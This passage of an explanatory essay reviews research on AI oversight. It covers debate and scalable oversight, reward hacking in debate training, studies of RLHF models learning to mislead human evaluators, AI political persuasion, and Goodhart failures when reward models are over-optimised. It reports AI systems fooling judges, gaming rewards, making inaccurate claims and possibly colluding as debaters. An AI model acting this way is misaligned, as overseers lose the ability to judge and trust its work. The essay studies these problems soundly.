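Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such a method, *debate*, in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human or a weaker AI system judges which is right. Training then rewards the winner. Debate is a form of *scalable oversight*, which helps people supervise systems whose work they could not evaluate unaided.

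Debate would favour the truth even though both debaters are trying to persuade, because each has something to gain by exposing the other's mistakes. A single persuader can lie safely if the judge is unlikely to notice. In a debate, an opponent who knows as much as the liar will look for the lie and explain it to the judge.

Suppose an honest argument wins half the time, and a lie raises the chance of winning to 70% if nobody exposes it but lowers it to 20% if somebody does. A judge working alone might spot the lie 10% of the time. The liar would win 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65% of the time, more often than with an honest argument. If an opponent raises the chance of exposure to 60%, the liar would win only 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40% of the time. Training would then favour honest arguments, even if neither system had honesty as a goal.

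This works only if lies are harder to defend than to expose. An opponent can invent a flaw in an honest argument, and a judge who can't follow the subject may believe the flaw is real. Judges might also favour whoever sounds more confident or writes more. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether honest arguments have an advantage in practice.

### What happened when people judged AI debates

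Khan and colleagues reported an encouraging early result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where the debaters had read a text that the judges could not see. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results further. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that when Khan's judges had a single adviser, they agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

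Debate was probably more useful because the debaters could read the hidden text and tell the judges things the judges could not otherwise learn. Another 2024 study found that when debaters had no such advantage, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges answering on their own.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject where people already held strong opinions. They had 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judge factual claims about the disease. In each debate, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them. Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

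Most of the advantage came from people with mainstream views. They moved from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Sceptics ended up at 69.0% after debates and 64.3% after a single adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

Recchia and colleagues tested a simpler method. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question an older OpenAI model and knew that it was usually but not always right. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. It seemed to help when the model's own answer was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

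Overall, participants got 71% of the questions right after consulting the model. The model alone got 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. In a second study, people who researched the answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Neither study fully tested debate, because nobody argued back and forth, but both put people in a position similar to that of an overseer who already believes that a system is usually right.

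The newest experiment with human judges, by Carro and colleagues, appeared in October 2026. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model than those used in the earlier studies. They argued about obscure scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, before judges without expertise. The study divided 507 participants between five arrangements. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read an ordinary debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who talked to a single adviser.

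The rise is statistically significant, but the judges were choosing between two answers, so guessing would have given them about 50%. They started unusually low and finished only a little above 50%. Another group, whom Carro and colleagues asked about a related question that the debate had not covered, got 58.4% right, which was not significantly better than guessing. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made only 28% of the judgements. An overseer could act on confident judgements and investigate the rest, but would then have to investigate most cases.

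These studies suggest that people judge factual claims modestly better after hearing two opposing AI systems than after hearing one that may be wrong. Even after the debates, judges were wrong about 30% of the time in Rahman's study and 42% in Carro's, which is far too often for an overseer to rely on a single debate for an important decision.

### Using debate to train a model

Training a system to win thousands of debates is different from reading one debate, and companies would need AI judges to do it because people can't read enough debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. One model played two roles, solving a problem and criticising the solution. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, judged whether the answer was right. If 6 of the judge's 8 votes favoured the solver,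 the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6% without a critic. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points).

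Kenton and colleagues consider steady accuracy more important than a higher peak. A developer who can't check the answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training at the right time.

The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers solved this by limiting each criticism to 150 words, but that left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to fooling the judge by default. The researchers could find and correct this problem because they had the right answers to compare with, which overseers of long-run plans would not have.

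AI judges gave mixed results in Carro and colleagues' experiments too. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A likely reason is that a critic can help only if it has knowledge the judge lacks. Kenton and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for the finding that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

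### Approval is also a proxy

The main objection to process-based oversight is that an overseer's approval is itself a proxy, because she can reward only plans that look good to her. If a company trains a system on her approval long enough, the system may learn what she overlooks, as the patrol system in the hypothetical city learned what its auditor missed.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) seemed to show this happening in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was right. After training, the models were no more accurate, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the stories and 18.3% for the programs. Wen and colleagues also report that the trained models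 wrote programs that were partly wrong and harder to read, yet passed all the evaluators' tests.

Later work has weakened this result. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software had cut the stories so short that, in roughly 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to work out the answer. The reward model never saw the story at all. Because of these two flaws, the model being trained had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

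Chandna and colleagues repeated part of the training with full stories and a newer model that reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only one of the settings and did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that training on approval can create a reason to mislead, but argue that the original experiment provides little evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training.

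The original team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real people with limited time can't check a long text for every answer.

Chandna and colleagues are right that the experiment doesn't represent the training of a well-supervised model, but it may still represent what happens when nobody can check the facts. A judge without the story can only reward an answer for sounding right. Someone who evaluates a ten-year plan today is in a similar position, because the events that would prove it wrong haven't happened yet. The corrected experiment also gives reason for optimism, since the model became much more accurate once it and its judge had the information they needed.

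### Whether help for the overseer can keep pace

Supporters of process-based oversight reply that the overseer can improve along with the systems, because each new generation of AI can provide better critics, summaries and searches for evidence. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a weaker judge was easier to fool, but an extra round of debate made up for this. Carro and colleagues found that groups of people who read a debate and then voted, with votes weighted by confidence, improved from 45.8% to 65.3%.

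Adding more AI judges worked less well. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve its accuracy. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because copies in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. After discussion, the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from five different models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore probably ask a different model.

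*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines how oversight changes as systems improve. It treats oversight as a contest between an overseer and a system that tries to evade it, and measures both sides' skill in four games, including debate. In debate, overseers did better as their general ability rose, while greater ability did not help the systems trying to fool them. But this version of debate assumes that the debaters argue against each other, and two copies of one model might cooperate instead.

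The same research found that debate was the most successful of the four games when the overseer was weaker than the system by a fixed amount. But in all four, success became less likely as the overseen system grew stronger. One proposed solution is a chain in which people oversee a slightly stronger system, which then helps to oversee a stronger one, and so on. The chain works only if every link does, so if each of five links has a 90% chance of working, and failures are independent, the whole chain has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵).

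The reply therefore holds as long as the help improves as fast as the systems it helps to judge and people have some independent way to check the help. Christiano's fifth premise is that people will eventually have no such way to check it. These experiments don't show that this will happen, since none of them involved systems that people were wholly unable to check.

### Questions without an answer key

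The researchers who ran these debate experiments knew the right answers, or at least had trusted ones, before the debates began. They needed those answers to measure the judges' accuracy, so none of the experiments tested whether debate helps people choose plans that turn out well years later.

The difference could matter, because a debater exposes a lie by pointing to something the judge can recognise as true. If one system tells Bob that Alice voted against a housing bill, the other can show him the record. If it tells him that Alice's programme will reduce poverty within ten years, the other can question the reasoning and mention places where similar programmes failed, but can't show him the result. It may be that neither system knows which is right. The experiments don't show whether the system with the better forecast would still tend to win, or the more fluent one.

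The MONA experiments show that limiting a system's optimisation to its next step can remove a reason to cheat. Two of the three experiments had only two steps and the third was a game on a grid, so they too leave untested whether people can give useful approval to the early steps of a plan that lasts for years, and how much worse the results would be than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Researchers could begin to test this with real decisions. Suppose forty towns must each choose between two ways of reducing truancy. Half the councils, chosen at random, read a debate between two AI systems before deciding, and the rest read a report from a single adviser. After ten years, researchers compare how many pupils in each group of towns finished school, which would show whether debate led to better long-run decisions by that one measure. But by then, councils would be using very different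 AI systems.

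## Whether successful persuasion serves the person persuaded

A voter who receives a message from Alice's campaign hears only one side, unlike a judge in a debate. Researchers have recently built the kind of AI system her campaign would want, one that chooses what to say by predicting how much it will change someone's mind. Their experiments measured how much such systems change people's opinions and how many of the systems' claims are false, but not whether the people who changed their minds went on to make better decisions.

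### Choosing each reply by its predicted effect

The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. About 42,000 people in the UK took part in its three experiments, some more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the researchers told each model which view to argue for. They measured persuasion as the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

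In two of the experiments, a reward model selected the replies for some of the persuading models. The researchers built it by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations, in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved, to predict that movement from the conversation so far. When a new participant sent a message, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

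The researchers also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table shows how each method changed the persuasiveness of two open models from Meta's Llama family. Without either method, these models moved opinion by 7.3 points on average.

| Method | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
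| Reward model chooses each reply | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |

The reward model made the open models nearly a third more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Imitation made them more accurate but not detectably more persuasive. An AI system with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. The system's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

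With the reward model, a small Llama model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points on top of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been more alike, which would give the reward model less variation to select from.

### More claims, true and false

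The number of factual claims in a conversation was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. The researchers tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values, and the most effective was telling the model to provide facts and evidence. This moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

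Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated how far someone could move opinion by combining the most persuasive model, strategy and training. The combination moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all the conversations, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. It made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. Someone talking to the most persuasive combination would therefore hear roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, instead of about 5 and 1.

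The researchers found little evidence that the models persuaded people by misleading them. When they told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. This test is weak evidence, since the instruction barely changed how much the model made up. But across all the conditions in the study, once they had allowed for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that more inaccurate claims went with more persuasion. They think inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of persuasion than its cause.

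In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that helped run the experiments, offers a possible explanation. A model that keeps adding claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker ones. It might give Alice's campaign five sound facts about her housing record, but if the campaign asks for thirty, some will probably be wrong.

True claims seem to change people's minds about as well as false ones, so a developer could probably require accuracy with only a modest loss of persuasiveness. But the reward model did not take accuracy into account, so it could not score a true reply above a false one with the same predicted persuasiveness.

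Models given information about the participant moved opinion only about 0.4 points more on average. This information included the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases also their age, politics and other details. Models without it could still respond to what the person wrote, though, and talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. An effect that lasted that long would matter to a campaign that reached voters shortly before an election. Alice would stay in office for years even if most of the people the campaign had persuaded soon returned to their earlier opinions.

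### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. In the first three, people discussed one of ten UK policy statements by text. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the facts-and-evidence strategy from the earlier study.

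| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten statements, had three weeks' notice, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half of them had held about 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers.

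Next, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI system that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance. The AI systems were still 4.1 points more persuasive.

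The AI systems' lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the systems to roughly human message length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. The restricted systems made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the difference between them and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

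This suggests that the AI systems won mainly by supplying more information, not by understanding the person better. The information could have helped people, but they seemed largely unable to tell which of it was true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

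In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something else, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants who had talked about Save the Children received another £1, and neither the AI systems nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

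### A changed opinion and a signature

Opinions are only a proxy for what a campaign wants, which is usually a vote, a donation or some other action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested how closely opinions and actions are linked. AI systems asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

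The systems that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With only 15 combinations, a moderate link could have been missed, but the second experiment found no clear link either. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies.

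Hackenburg and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures rose mostly among people who already supported it. Someone who agrees with a cause may need prompting to act, which more facts won't necessarily provide.

If Alice's campaign trained a system on survey answers, the system might therefore become good at changing opinions but poor at getting people to vote. The campaign could correct this by training on turnout instead, but that would not make the system any better at helping Bob decide.

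### Arguing for an assigned side

In the *Science* experiments, the researchers politically balanced the positions they assigned to the models. For part of the set, they had GPT-4o write two liberal-leaning and two conservative-leaning positions on each of 90 topics, such as public sector pay. A model succeeded if the participant moved towards its assigned position, whether that position was wise or foolish, so its success was no evidence that the position was right.

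The debaters in the later study chose statements they expected to argue persuasively, which were not necessarily the best supported. Neither study measured whether participants' new opinions fitted their values better, or whether they later made choices they were glad of. Some participants may well have benefited, since most of the claims they heard were accurate and an argument assigned by a researcher can still be right, but the results don't show how many did.

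Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the later study, AI persuaded better than the trained people it was compared with in text conversations. But the claim about self-interest remains untested, because nobody established which policies were in a participant's interest, and giving a few pence to a children's charity is at most a small sacrifice.

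### Conspiracy theories

It is easier to tell whether persuasion helped someone when the belief can be checked against evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether the right facts could change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought that facts would hardly affect these beliefs because they meet a psychological need. Rand told MIT Sloan that believers in the same theory have different arguments for it, so someone trying to rebut it may not be prepared for the ones they meet. A language model can answer almost any of these arguments.

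In a study covered in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated the strength of their belief. GPT-4 Turbo then replied with evidence against their particular reasons, and they could object or ask for more. Belief fell by 20% on average among more than 2,000 people, and the change lasted for at least two months. It fell less among people who called the belief central to their worldview.

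People don't seem to have changed their minds merely because they trust machines. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that belief fell even when participants thought they were talking to a human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude that chatbots work despite people seeing them as AI.

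If a theory is false, someone who comes to doubt it for good reasons is better informed. In these experiments, the persuader's goal matched the participant's interest in the truth only because the researchers had chosen that goal. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* notes that the chatbot doesn't argue against a claim that is provably true.

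In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a model argue against a conspiracy theory with some participants and in favour of one with others. The model was effective at both. They conclude that people are not inherently more resistant to AI that misleads them than to AI that informs them.

The truth did have some advantages. Arguments against conspiracy theories produced more of the large changes in belief than arguments for them did, and a later correction could reverse the effect of the arguments for them. When the researchers told the model to provide only accurate information, it became far worse at promoting the theories. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote them.

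An accuracy rule probably works well here because a false conspiracy theory has few true facts to support it. Bob's vote is different because true facts support both sides. Suppose 15 facts about Alice's record count in her favour and 15 count against her. A system that never makes a false claim can tell Bob only the first 15 if her campaign runs it, or only the second 15 if her opponent's does. Either way, Bob learns 15 facts but gets a badly distorted picture of her record. Hearing the other side, as in a debate between two models, would give him the missing 15.

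Evidence is also thinner while events are still happening. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. Their setting is closer to Bob's, since some of the facts he needs don't exist yet when he votes.

### What "reliably" means outside a paid survey

Hackenburg and colleagues write that AI systems were "reliably more persuasive than expert humans". "Reliably" is justified within their experiments, where the systems were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, on all ten issues and among nearly every kind of participant. The researchers also estimated the effects of individual human persuaders, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI systems' average.

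But "reliably" describes an average across many people who had agreed to take part. Some will have moved a long way and others hardly at all, so a shift of about 13 points on a 100-point scale doesn't mean that an AI system could reliably change the vote of Bob or any other particular person.

Participants were also paid, and the policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A campaign can't count on that much attention. If it offered a similar conversation to 100,000 voters, 2,000 accepted, and opinion among those 2,000 moved by 13 points, the average shift across all 100,000 would be only 0.26 points. A much less persuasive message that everyone saw could have a larger total effect. But participants in the *Science* experiments stayed for seven exchanges on average, even though they could leave after two and keep their fee, so some people may be willing to talk about politics with a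 chatbot.

The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, had to type, and could not paste in prepared answers. Canvassers might do better face to face, and a friend or family doctor might do better than any stranger. The AI systems' lead therefore applies most directly to text conversations between strangers, which already include much online campaigning and fundraising.

Persuasion could have larger effects outside the experiments if people talk to the same system every day, but nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations make a change of opinion larger or longer-lasting. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had little evidence of anyone using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale, but warned that this might change.

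### Measuring the decision instead of the change of mind

To find out whether persuasion serves people, researchers need a decision where they can later measure the results of both the option a person chose and the one they turned down. The choice of an electricity tariff would be suitable. Suppose several thousand households have to choose between a flat price and a tariff that is cheap at night and expensive by day. The cheaper option will differ between households, depending mostly on when they use electricity.

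Before any conversation, each household would write down what it wanted from a tariff, such as a low bill or a predictable one. Researchers would then divide the households at random into four groups:

- one talks to an AI system that argues for the flat price;
- one talks to an AI system that argues for the night tariff;
- one talks to an AI system that has instructions to help the household decide;
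- one has no conversation.

After a year, the researchers would use meter readings to estimate what each household would have paid on each tariff. Some households would change their habits to suit their chosen tariff, so the researchers should also compare average bills between the groups. They would ask each household whether it got what it originally said it wanted, and whether it would choose the same tariff again.

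Suppose each of two tariffs is cheaper for half the households, and 60% of households would choose their cheaper one without talking to an AI system. A persuasive system then gets 15% of households to switch to the tariff it argues for. The share choosing their cheaper tariff rises to 75% in the half for which the system's choice is cheaper, and falls to 45% in the other half. The overall share is still 60%, so the system has changed many decisions without improving them on average.

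Now suppose 70% of the households that talked to the helpful system choose the cheaper tariff. The system has moved some households to the flat price and an equal number to the night tariff, so half of them still choose each one. The persuasive system would score 15 points and the helpful system zero on the usual measure, movement towards one option, even though only the helpful system improved people's decisions.

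Researchers can't directly measure the quality of Bob's vote, but they could test parts of his decision. They could check whether he can answer factual questions about both candidates, and whether he keeps his choice after hearing the best case against it. A year later, they could check whether specific predictions from the conversation came true, such as that Alice would pass her housing bill. Randomly assigning voters to an adviser or a persuader would show whether the adviser did better on each measure, but the researchers would still have to decide how much each one mattered to the quality of a vote.

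## How far a proxy can be pushed before it fails

In Hackenburg and colleagues' largest persuasion study, a reward model chose the reply it scored highest from 12 candidates, or from 20 in the last experiment. A developer could have it choose from 1,000, or spend months training a system to maximise its scores. Whether this extra optimisation improves the outcome the developer wants depends mostly on the kinds of error in the proxy.

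### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link to the target:

- *Regressional*: the proxy contains error, so choosing the highest score also tends to choose a large error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
- *Extremal*: the proxy tracks the target over the usual range but not at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in a storm stronger than its makers designed it for.
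- *Causal*: someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the target. A teacher who alters her pupils' marks hasn't taught them anything.
- *Adversarial*: other people respond to the proxy in pursuit of their own goals. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

A single proxy can fail in several of these ways at once. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, loan applicants pursue their own goal by faking traits that raise their score without making them more likely to repay.

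Regressional failure affects every inexact proxy, but *Embedded Agency* suggests it is the easiest form to overcome, because ordinary statistics can allow for it. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the proxy and the goal can change sharply at scores nobody has seen before.

### When the errors are modest and random

Suppose a chatbot writes several answers to a question, and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The score *U* is the answer's true quality *V* plus an error *X*. Quality and error vary independently, each along a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected quality of an answer with score *u* is then

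*u* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)) = *u*/2

where the variance, Var, is the square of the standard deviation. The table shows what happens when the reward model picks from more answers.

| Answers to choose from | Expected score of the chosen answer | Its expected true quality | Expected quality with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.30 | 1.15 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

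Only half of the apparent gain is real, but the true quality of the chosen answer still doubles when the chatbot writes 1,000 answers instead of 12. Even if the reward model's errors had nine times the variance of true quality, so that only a tenth of the apparent gain was real, the answer chosen from 1,000 would still be about half a point better than the one chosen from 12.

In this situation, pushing the proxy harder never makes the results worse, although the extra answers may cost more than they are worth. Someone who knows the size of the errors can also halve every score to get a realistic estimate of quality. This supports the statisticians' view of proxies, since better measurement improves results and mediocre measurement does no harm.

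### When the errors are rare but enormous

Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains an odd phrase that adds a random amount between 100 and 1,000 to its score but has no connection with its quality. Whenever such an answer is among the candidates, the reward model picks it, although it is on average no better than an answer chosen at random.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one contains the phrase | Expected true quality of the chosen answer |
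|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1% | 1.14 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

The proxy would look good to a developer who stopped at 100 answers. If the developer went on to 10,000, the scores would keep rising, but the result would be no better than picking an answer at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. A quantity has a *heavy tail* if the chance of a value above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as *x* grows. Personal wealth has a heavy tail, while height has a light one, since nobody is ten times as tall as average. If a proxy's errors are independent of the target and have a sufficiently heavier tail, choosing ever higher proxy scores eventually brings no improvement in the target at all. If the independent errors have light enough tails and the target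 has no upper limit, the target keeps improving.

The "catastrophe" in the title therefore means that all the effort is wasted, not necessarily that the results are worse than at the start. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the very highest scores correspond to lower values of the target if the errors follow a power law (a particularly heavy-tailed pattern) with a thicker tail than the target's. It also warns that tests before release may miss the problem, because an algorithm can change its surroundings once people start to use it.

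Developers commonly try to prevent such failures by penalising a model for moving too far from its behaviour before training. They measure the distance with the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the original model gives answer *y* with probability *P*₀(*y*) and the trained model gives it with probability *P*(*y*), the divergence is the sum over all answers of

*P*(*y*) × log(*P*(*y*) / *P*₀(*y*))

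The divergence between the trained model and the original is zero if training changes nothing, and it grows as the model favours answers it once rarely gave. Choosing the best of *n* answers gives a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.57 for the best of 12.

This penalty gives little protection against rare, enormous errors. Suppose training raises the share of answers with the odd phrase from 0.1% to 1%. The average score rises by about 5, more than twice the rise from choosing the best of 12 ordinary answers, but the divergence is only about 0.014. The developer sees a much higher score and little change in the model, but the answers are no more useful. Kwa and colleagues show that when the errors are truly heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with arbitrarily little divergence. Capping scores at 5 would help, because the same change in behaviour would then raise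 the average by less than 0.05.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. The larger model's scores for text written by a chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. They then used an automated search to find text with unusually high scores. If the chatbot had produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time, its average score would have risen by less than 0.03. The divergence from its usual output would have been about 13, because the chatbot was so unlikely to write that text.

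These results are reassuring about reward models of that period, but less so about proxies in general. The proof that light-tailed errors are safe assumes the errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is untrue in practice. A developer might also reward a system directly for something like the money it earns, which can vary far more widely than a reward model's scores.

### When the proxy leaves something out

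A proxy can also perfectly measure some of the things people want and omit the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who values several features of the world and a machine whose score includes only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, so more of one can mean less of another.

Their example is a service that recommends posts. Its designer values the sum of advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the posts and the well-being of the community. Because users have limited attention, the squares of these four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The designer puts only revenue and engagement into the score, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table shows one possible path from illustrative starting values.

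| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designer gains, because the service was neglecting revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, each further improvement in the score does more harm to diversity and well-being than it does good elsewhere. The score rises smoothly through the midpoint, so nobody could tell from the score alone when to stop.

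Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature left out of its score ends at the lowest possible value. They also give the exact conditions under which any incomplete score must eventually make the person arbitrarily badly off. The omitted features must be able to fall low enough, an extreme shortage of one feature must be impossible to offset with any feasible increase in the others, and the machine must keep optimising the same score indefinitely.

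These conditions suggest two remedies. The first is a minimum standard. If a law kept diversity and well-being from falling below 4, the highest-scoring state would have revenue and engagement of about 5.8 each and a true value of 19.7, compared with 16 at the start. That would preserve most of the possible benefit. The second is to change the score at intervals as conditions change, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can gain from this too.

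Optimists such as Ngo expect institutions to respond this way. The model supports them as long as someone notices that an omitted feature is falling, and otherwise supports Christiano. The designer of the recommendation service is most likely to leave out community well-being, and would also find its decline hardest to notice.

### Measuring the rise and fall

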